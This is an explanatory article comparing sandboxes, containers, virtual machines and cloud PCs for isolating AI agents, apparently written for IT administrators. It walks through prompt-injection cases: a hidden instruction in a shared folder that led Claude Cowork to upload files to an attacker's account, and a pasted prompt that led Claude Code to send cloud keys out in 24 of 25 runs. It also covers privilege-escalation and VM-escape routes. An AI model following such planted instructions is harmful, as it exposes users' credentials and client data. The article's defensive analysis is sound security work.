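Flaws in the kernel or in a device driver sometimes let a program running under a standard account gain administrator or system rights, which is called elevation of privilege. Microsoft regularly fixes such flaws in its monthly updates. If the program that the misled agent downloaded exploits such a flaw, it can bypass the ACLs on Maria's profile. Because Maria is signed in at the same time, the program can also copy her logon token and act as her, which lets it decrypt her saved passwords even though their encryption is tied to her account. It can then edit the log on the laptop.

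Agents don't create this weakness, since an intruder who takes over an ordinary program under a standard account could do the same. But an agent writes and runs new code as part of its normal work, and an attacker can plant an instruction that determines what code it runs. Instead of tricking Maria into starting a program, the attacker may only have to get a document containing that instruction into her invoice folder.

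Process containers can block a program's access to part of the kernel. Holmwood found that when a policy gives a program no graphical interface, MXC starts it with access to win32k.sys disabled. The program then can't exploit flaws in this large kernel component, which handles windows and graphics. The same restriction would be impractical in a session container with a desktop, because an agent that clicks through Excel there needs the component.

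Maruccia wrote in *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS* (November 2025) that agent workspaces would offer isolation comparable to a virtual machine's. On its support page, Microsoft claims only that a workspace provides security isolation. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the host. Researchers have found ways out of sandboxes of every design, including virtual machines, so all of them still need to be updated quickly.

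### Whether MXC is a security boundary

In its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code or data with different levels of trust. It generally undertakes to fix serious flaws that let somebody cross such a boundary. The criteria have long included the boundaries between users and between sessions. Other protections may still be useful, but Microsoft doesn't make the same commitment to fix ways around them.

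In June 2026, Microsoft's MXC project page carried a warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". A profile is the set of limits that MXC applies to a program. The warning meant that developers shouldn't rely on MXC to set up the separation between Windows accounts correctly. That separation was already an established security boundary, so the warning didn't mean that any standard account could read Maria's files.

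The filter that stops an app from sharing whole drives and system folders compares the text of folder names. Its developers noted that it could miss shortened names such as PROGRA~1, links that lead to another folder, and network paths. If MXC and Windows share too much with the agent, it can reach files it shouldn't, even when the account boundary works as designed.

Microsoft said the warning applied to the early preview and that it would correct the overly permissive policies before general release. Since that release on 7 October, it doesn't appear to have said that a session container is a security boundary, or when it would treat a bypass as a flaw to fix. CodeReport Global points out that general availability isn't a security certification, and that the claims about enforcement are still Microsoft's own. No independent test of session containers appears to have been published since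 the release.

Microsoft doesn't consider the security boundary of Windows containers, an older product that companies mostly use to run server software, robust if the container's design lets a process with administrator rights interact with the host machine. The rule doesn't formally cover MXC, but the protection an agent account provides also depends on whether its processes have administrator rights, and Microsoft hasn't documented the account's exact privileges. Until it does, a company can use session containers to reduce the damage from its own agents' mistakes, but code from unknown sources needs stronger isolation.

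### The criticism of November 2025 and Microsoft's reply

When the agent workspace reached testers, its critics relied mainly on Microsoft's own warnings. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported that only users who understood the security implications should switch it on. Maruccia saw no reason for "any cautious user or reputable enterprise" to use the feature, perhaps ever.

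Other critics objected to leaving the judgement to users. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the technology site Ars Technica that people may not understand a permission prompt or may get used to clicking "yes", and that the prompt then no longer works as a security boundary. A warning about cross-prompt injection doesn't help Maria much, since she can't see instructions written in white text on a white background.

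Microsoft replied on the support page that the switch is "a security feature" for agents and that more detailed controls would follow before general release. Whether the feature adds risk depends on what the user would do without it. If Maria would otherwise run the same agent under her own account, a separate account makes her safer. If she installs an agent because Windows now advertises a safe place for one, attackers gain a way into her laptop that they didn't have before. Neither side produced figures on how many people would fall into each group.

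Later releases addressed some of the objections. After the consent settings of December 2025, one switch no longer opened the six folders to every agent, but Maria had more prompts to judge. MXC moved part of the decision to developers, who can now limit files and connections in advance, and in November Intune began to let companies overrule the developers for some process containers. These limits are a reasonable answer to Fernandes because they apply without a prompt and so don't depend on Maria's attention. However, they cover only apps whose makers have adopted MXC, and companies still could not set a central limit for session containers.

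No one, including Microsoft, has solved prompt injection. In its June 2026 description of Windows platform security, Microsoft promises that containment keeps unpredictable behaviour from becoming "uncontrollable risk", which is a claim about how much damage an agent can do. Maruccia's advice to stay away altogether now seems too broad for an agent that sorts copies of invoices with no internet connection, but it remains sound for one that reads strangers' email, has access to the client list and can send messages on its own.

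## Other boundaries: restricted processes, virtual machines and cloud PCs

Some agents need tighter limits than a separate account provides, and others need easier access to Maria's tools. These agents can run in a restricted process inside her own session, in a virtual machine on her laptop, or on a PC in Microsoft's cloud. The choice depends on what each boundary isolates, whose identity appears in the logs, how much start-up time and memory the boundary needs, whether the agent can use Maria's apps and files, and how much work the setup creates for Tom.

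### Restricted processes

A process container runs the agent's programs in Maria's session but removes most of their rights. On Windows it usually relies on AppContainer, which Microsoft originally built for Microsoft Store apps. A program in an AppContainer starts with almost no access, and its developer adds named capabilities that each give access to one type of resource. For example, `internetClient` allows outgoing connections.

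Holmwood traced how MXC started such a program in June 2026. MXC gave it a fresh set of environment variables, so access keys in the calling app's variables didn't reach the agent. It then created the program in a suspended state and applied the limits on the clipboard and simulated clicks before letting it run. MXC applied these limits through a job object, which Windows uses to restrict a group of processes.

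How MXC controlled file access depended on the version of Windows. On versions with a new function for starting sandboxed programs, MXC passed the whole policy to that function and Windows set up the container. On other versions, a standard copy of MXC edited the ACLs of the user's files. Microsoft published documentation for the new function on 26 May 2026, which Holmwood took as a strong sign that the function would become the standard method.

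The counterpart on macOS is Seatbelt, the mechanism behind Apple's app sandbox. MXC writes a profile for it, a list of rules that first denies everything and then allows the folders in the policy. Later rules override earlier ones, so MXC puts denied folders at the end. Seatbelt can't filter connections by host name, so in the June code, a developer who allowed access to one website on a Mac allowed access to all of them.

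On Linux, MXC uses Bubblewrap by default. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the system, including which folders exist and which other programs are running, and doesn't need administrator rights. MXC first shows the program the whole disk as read-only, then makes the policy's writable folders writable and covers the denied ones with empty folders. The program can therefore read whatever the user can unless the policy hides it. The same policy can expose far more on Linux than on Windows, where an AppContainer can open very little until the policy allows it.

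Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program give up access to files before it does anything risky. Every program it starts inherits the restriction. Codex used Landlock, according to Holmwood, but Codex's Linux sandbox moved to Bubblewrap in version 0.115, according to *Windows*, OpenAI's guide to running Codex on that system. Other tools still use Landlock, including Guardian Shell, which InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes as combining it with other kernel features to apply a separate policy to each agent without changing the agent's code.

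### Why coding agents stay in the user's session

A coding agent calls compilers, Git and dozens of other tools that the programmer has already installed and configured. In a process container, the agent can use them where they are. The container also starts quickly, because the computer doesn't have to create an account or boot a second operating system.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding a sandbox based on Seatbelt and Bubblewrap reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Inside the sandbox, the agent could read files and change those in the project without asking, but had no network access by default.

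According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI rejected AppContainer because it suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, whereas Codex may call any program on the machine. OpenAI also considered running Codex at a low integrity level, a Windows label for less trusted programs. But the project folder would then have needed the same label, which would have let every other low-integrity program write there too.

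By October 2026 Codex had nevertheless built in MXC, whose process containers can use AppContainer. MXC's permissive and learning modes partly meet Wiesen's objection.

Another weakness of a process container is that the program that starts it runs outside it, with the user's full rights. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the most direct case, a programmer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the file and ran the command at start-up, before it asked whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading such files. A sandbox for the agent's later commands would not have helped, because the attacker's command ran outside it.

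### Virtual machines on the user's computer

A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel, files and programs. The best-documented example for office work is Claude Cowork, which Anthropic has redesigned twice.

In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. It could access the folder the user had selected and a folder for Claude's settings, but nothing else on the host. The user's sign-ins stayed outside the virtual machine. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the virtual machine on a Mac used four processor cores, a 10 GB disk image and 4 GB of memory, which is half the memory of an 8 GB laptop.

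Holmwood still described this design in June 2026, but Anthropic had already changed it by late May. Anthropic had moved the agent loop, which calls the model and chooses each action, out of the virtual machine because all of Cowork had been unusable when the machine failed to start. Code that Claude wrote still ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic had also moved local connectors out, partly because some needed databases on the host.

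On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to its own servers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that users can't switch back, although they can finish tasks they had already started locally. Anthropic directs users to Claude Code if they want to run new tasks on their own computers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, existing desktop deployments can still run tasks locally, and organisations can turn cloud sessions off without losing local execution.

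Each cloud session runs in a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys afterwards. If a task needs a file from Maria's laptop, the desktop app sends a copy from a folder she has connected. Her laptop doesn't have to run the virtual machine, but her clients' bank details go to Anthropic's servers, so her firm has to decide whether its contracts allow that.

Strong isolation also doesn't prevent leaks through a permitted connection. The local version of Cowork had to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so its filter allowed that address. An outside researcher put a file in the shared folder. It contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter had checked the destination but not which account received the files. Anthropic now has a proxy inside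 the virtual machine that rejects any key except the machine's own.

Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reported in July 2026 that researchers had used a Linux vulnerability to escape Cowork's virtual machine and change files on the host Mac.

The isolation makes supervision harder for Tom. Security software on the laptop treats the virtual machine as one program and can't inspect the commands inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

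### MXC's micro-virtual machines

A micro-virtual machine contains only the parts of an operating system that one task needs, so it can start faster and use less memory than a full virtual machine. The MXC code of June 2026 included two, NanVix and Hyperlight.

With NanVix, MXC copies the files in the user's folder to a temporary location, lets the agent work on the copies rather than the originals, and copies the writable files back when the program ends normally. If the program runs out of time or the small operating system crashes, the originals stay as they were. But copying the files back could overwrite changes Maria made in the meantime.

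Hyperlight runs Python code and restores a saved state before each run, so a malicious script can't leave anything in the virtual machine's memory for the next script.

MXC could also start Windows Sandbox, a disposable copy of Windows that comes with the Pro and Enterprise editions. In June, however, MXC reused that copy between runs, so one script's changes could affect the next.

All of these options required an experimental switch in June. A further option, `vm`, had not been implemented. PCtipp's *Windows für hybride Intelligenz* reported in October that MXC was generally available on Windows, but didn't list the options this covered. It is unclear whether all the virtual machine options are still experimental, so developers should check the project page before relying on one.

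### A cloud PC for each task

Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent temporary use of a whole Windows PC in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft made the service generally available in the week of 1 June 2026. It is meant for work in ordinary Windows programs. TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* notes that many of these programs have no API, an interface through which other software could use them directly.

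Tom first creates a pool of cloud PCs in Intune. For some Microsoft agents, such as Researcher, the setup takes place in their own portals instead. A task then goes through these steps:

1. The app that manages the agent checks out a PC from the pool. If it repeats the request after a network error, it doesn't get a second PC.
2. The agent signs in with its own Entra agent user and works through screenshots, clicks, keystrokes and commands.
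3. The app checks the PC back in, and the service resets it before another agent can use it.

The reset removes the profiles and permissions that an agent account can leave behind on a laptop, as well as any program the agent installed because of a planted instruction. It does not recall emails the agent has sent or undo changes it has made in online services.

The records should also be better than those on Maria's laptop, because she and the agent each have an Entra identity. Microsoft claims that administrators can trace a task from her prompt in Agent 365, through the sign-in records, to the agent's access to data. If this works as described, Tom could find out whether anyone asked for the nine invoices to be deleted, and who.

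The agent runs on a cloud PC, so it doesn't slow down Maria's laptop or keep it awake. Companies can prepare cloud PCs in advance for busy periods and pay according to use. But the agent doesn't have Maria's apps or local files, so Tom has to install the apps on the cloud PCs, and the files must be somewhere the agent user can reach.

Until November 2026, this largely kept agents from using programs and files on a company's own servers. Microsoft then announced a preview that gives agents access to them. *Windows 365 for Agents*, by the consultant Marcussen (2026), explains this access in detail. The agent needs both a network path and permission, which it gets separately.

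Microsoft's Global Secure Access software on the cloud PC provides the network path by sending traffic to a connector program on a server inside the company. To handle permission, Entra issues a Kerberos ticket, which Windows file servers have long accepted as proof of identity. The ticket contains the SIDs of the agent's groups in the company's directory. The file server compares these SIDs with its existing ACLs, as it would for an employee, so the company doesn't need to redesign the server's permissions or the application.

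In the accounting company, Tom could add the agent user to a group that can read the supplier folder. A local agent account on Maria's laptop can't get that access. However, the agent user's rights would still not be tied to Maria's.

To use the preview, the company needs Intune and Agent 365 licences, a licence for private network access, a working local directory, admission to the preview of the Kerberos feature, and a billing arrangement. If it uses Copilot Credits, Microsoft's newer billing arrangement, the checkout fails when no spending policy covers the agent, and Tom might think the agent itself is broken.

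Microsoft was also testing persistent cloud PCs for agents in a private preview. These would presumably keep an agent's programs and settings between tasks, but they could also keep the results of a successful attack.

A cloud PC protects the employee's computer better than it protects the company's data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026) quotes a warning that the bigger risk for companies is data exposure, because agents can reach several systems and send emails or publish content without constant oversight. An agent with permission to do these things can still do them after its cloud PC is reset.

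### Accounts that other software creates

OpenAI gave Codex its own Windows accounts before Microsoft released MXC. Its reason had little to do with hiding files from the agent.

As Wiesen describes it, the first version of the Codex sandbox ran commands under the programmer's account with a restricted token. It added an artificial SID to the token, and Windows allowed a command to change a file only if both the programmer and that SID had permission. This worked well for files, but to block the network, Codex could only change settings such as the proxy address, which any program could ignore.

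Windows Firewall can't enforce the block with a rule for that artificial SID, and a rule for the programmer's account would have cut off the programmer too. OpenAI therefore created two local accounts: CodexSandboxOffline, which a firewall rule blocks from the internet, and CodexSandboxOnline, which the rule doesn't cover. The restricted token still limits which files the commands can change.

The setup program then gives these accounts read access to the programmer's profile, because OpenAI wanted commands to be able to read the same files as before. Microsoft's session containers block access to the profile but leave the network open unless someone restricts it. A company therefore can't tell what an agent can access just from knowing that it has its own account.

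Because the accounts have fixed names, Tom can write a firewall rule or a folder denial once and expect it to keep working, and he can easily recognise a log entry under CodexSandboxOffline. But the names don't distinguish one Codex task from another. According to Pureinfotech's *What is the CodexSandboxUser account on Windows 11?*, people who have uninstalled Codex can delete the accounts. If Codex is still installed, it may create them again.

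Setup requires an administrator, and company laptops may not allow software to create accounts or change the firewall. Codex then falls back to the older design, which OpenAI calls weaker. A company that blocks new local accounts to keep intruders out may therefore reduce the protection around Codex. By default, both designs run commands on a private desktop, which helps keep those commands away from the programmer's windows.

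On a Mac or Linux computer, the owner of an agent such as OpenClaw could also create a separate user account by hand, install the agent there and share one folder with it. The account must not have administrator rights, and on Linux it should not belong to the `docker` group, whose members can usually gain full control of the machine. The owner should also check that the new account can't read the owner's home folder, which some Linux systems allow by default.

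A second user account would protect personal files on the computer reasonably well, but the agent could still use the internet and any online account its owner connected. Running OpenClaw in a virtual machine or on a separate device, as Microsoft advises, is safer.

### The boundaries compared

The separate account in this table is the one in an MXC session container.

| | Separate account and session | Process container | Local virtual machine | Windows 365 for Agents |
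|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | The user's profile, settings and desktop | Whatever the policy withholds within the user's session | Everything on the host except shared folders and permitted connections | The user's whole PC |
| Identity in the logs | The agent's own SID | The user's SID in the ordinary Windows log | Usually only the virtual machine's program on the host | The agent's Entra identity, alongside the user's |
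| Start-up and resource cost | A new account and session; no published figures | Little more than starting a program | A second operating system; 4 GB of memory for Cowork on a Mac | Almost nothing on the user's PC; the company pays for use |
| Access to the user's apps and files | Apps installed for everyone, and shared folders | The user's own tools and files, if the policy allows them | Shared folders, with separate copies of apps | Apps installed on the cloud PC, and files online; company servers in preview |
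| Administrative work | Folder permissions, network rules and leftover accounts | A policy for each agent | Updates, shared folders and exported logs | Pools, licences, billing and server access |

The Codex accounts fall between the two left-hand columns. They have their own SIDs, as in a session container, but can read most of the user's files, as many process containers can.

### Choosing a boundary for three agents

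For a coding assistant, I would not give up the programmer's own tools to gain a separate SID.

The better choice is a process container that blocks network access and the folders that hold access keys. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what happens without those limits by sending an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud access keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was little sign of an attack, but blocking either the network or the folder would have stopped the theft. A virtual machine is safer if the programmer wants to run a stranger's project, because the project's code may itself be malicious.

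A desktop automation agent needs windows to click in, and these should be separate from Maria's. A process container would leave the agent on her desktop. A virtual machine helps only if the apps the agent uses run inside it. Pluto Security quotes Anthropic's warning that when Claude operates apps in Cowork, it works on the user's actual desktop, outside the virtual machine.

Maria's old firm has one laptop and no Intune, so a session container is the practical choice, with a dedicated folder and an accounting program installed for all users. The larger company would do better with cloud PCs for regular work, because they give the agent a company identity and start clean each time. While the connection to the company's own servers is in preview, the company should try it on a few harmless tasks. In both cases, the accounting service should require a person to approve payments.

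An agent that handles untrusted files should open them in a virtual machine that holds only copies of them, has no saved sign-ins, and is deleted after each batch. Until the status of MXC's own virtual machines is clearer, Tom could use Windows Sandbox with its network switched off, or a cloud PC whose agent user has very few permissions.

The model usually runs on a remote server, so the text of the files still has to leave the virtual machine. The program that sends it should have no other tools, or an instruction hidden in the files could make it act outside the machine. For invoices, the program could return only a supplier number, a date and an amount, and ordinary code could check each value before a second agent enters it in the accounts. A free-text field for comments would let an attacker's instructions through to the second agent. According to Anthropic, an agent that reads untrusted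 content for another agent can isolate that content by returning structured facts instead of raw text, but attackers gain a new route if the second agent trusts those results more than other tool output.
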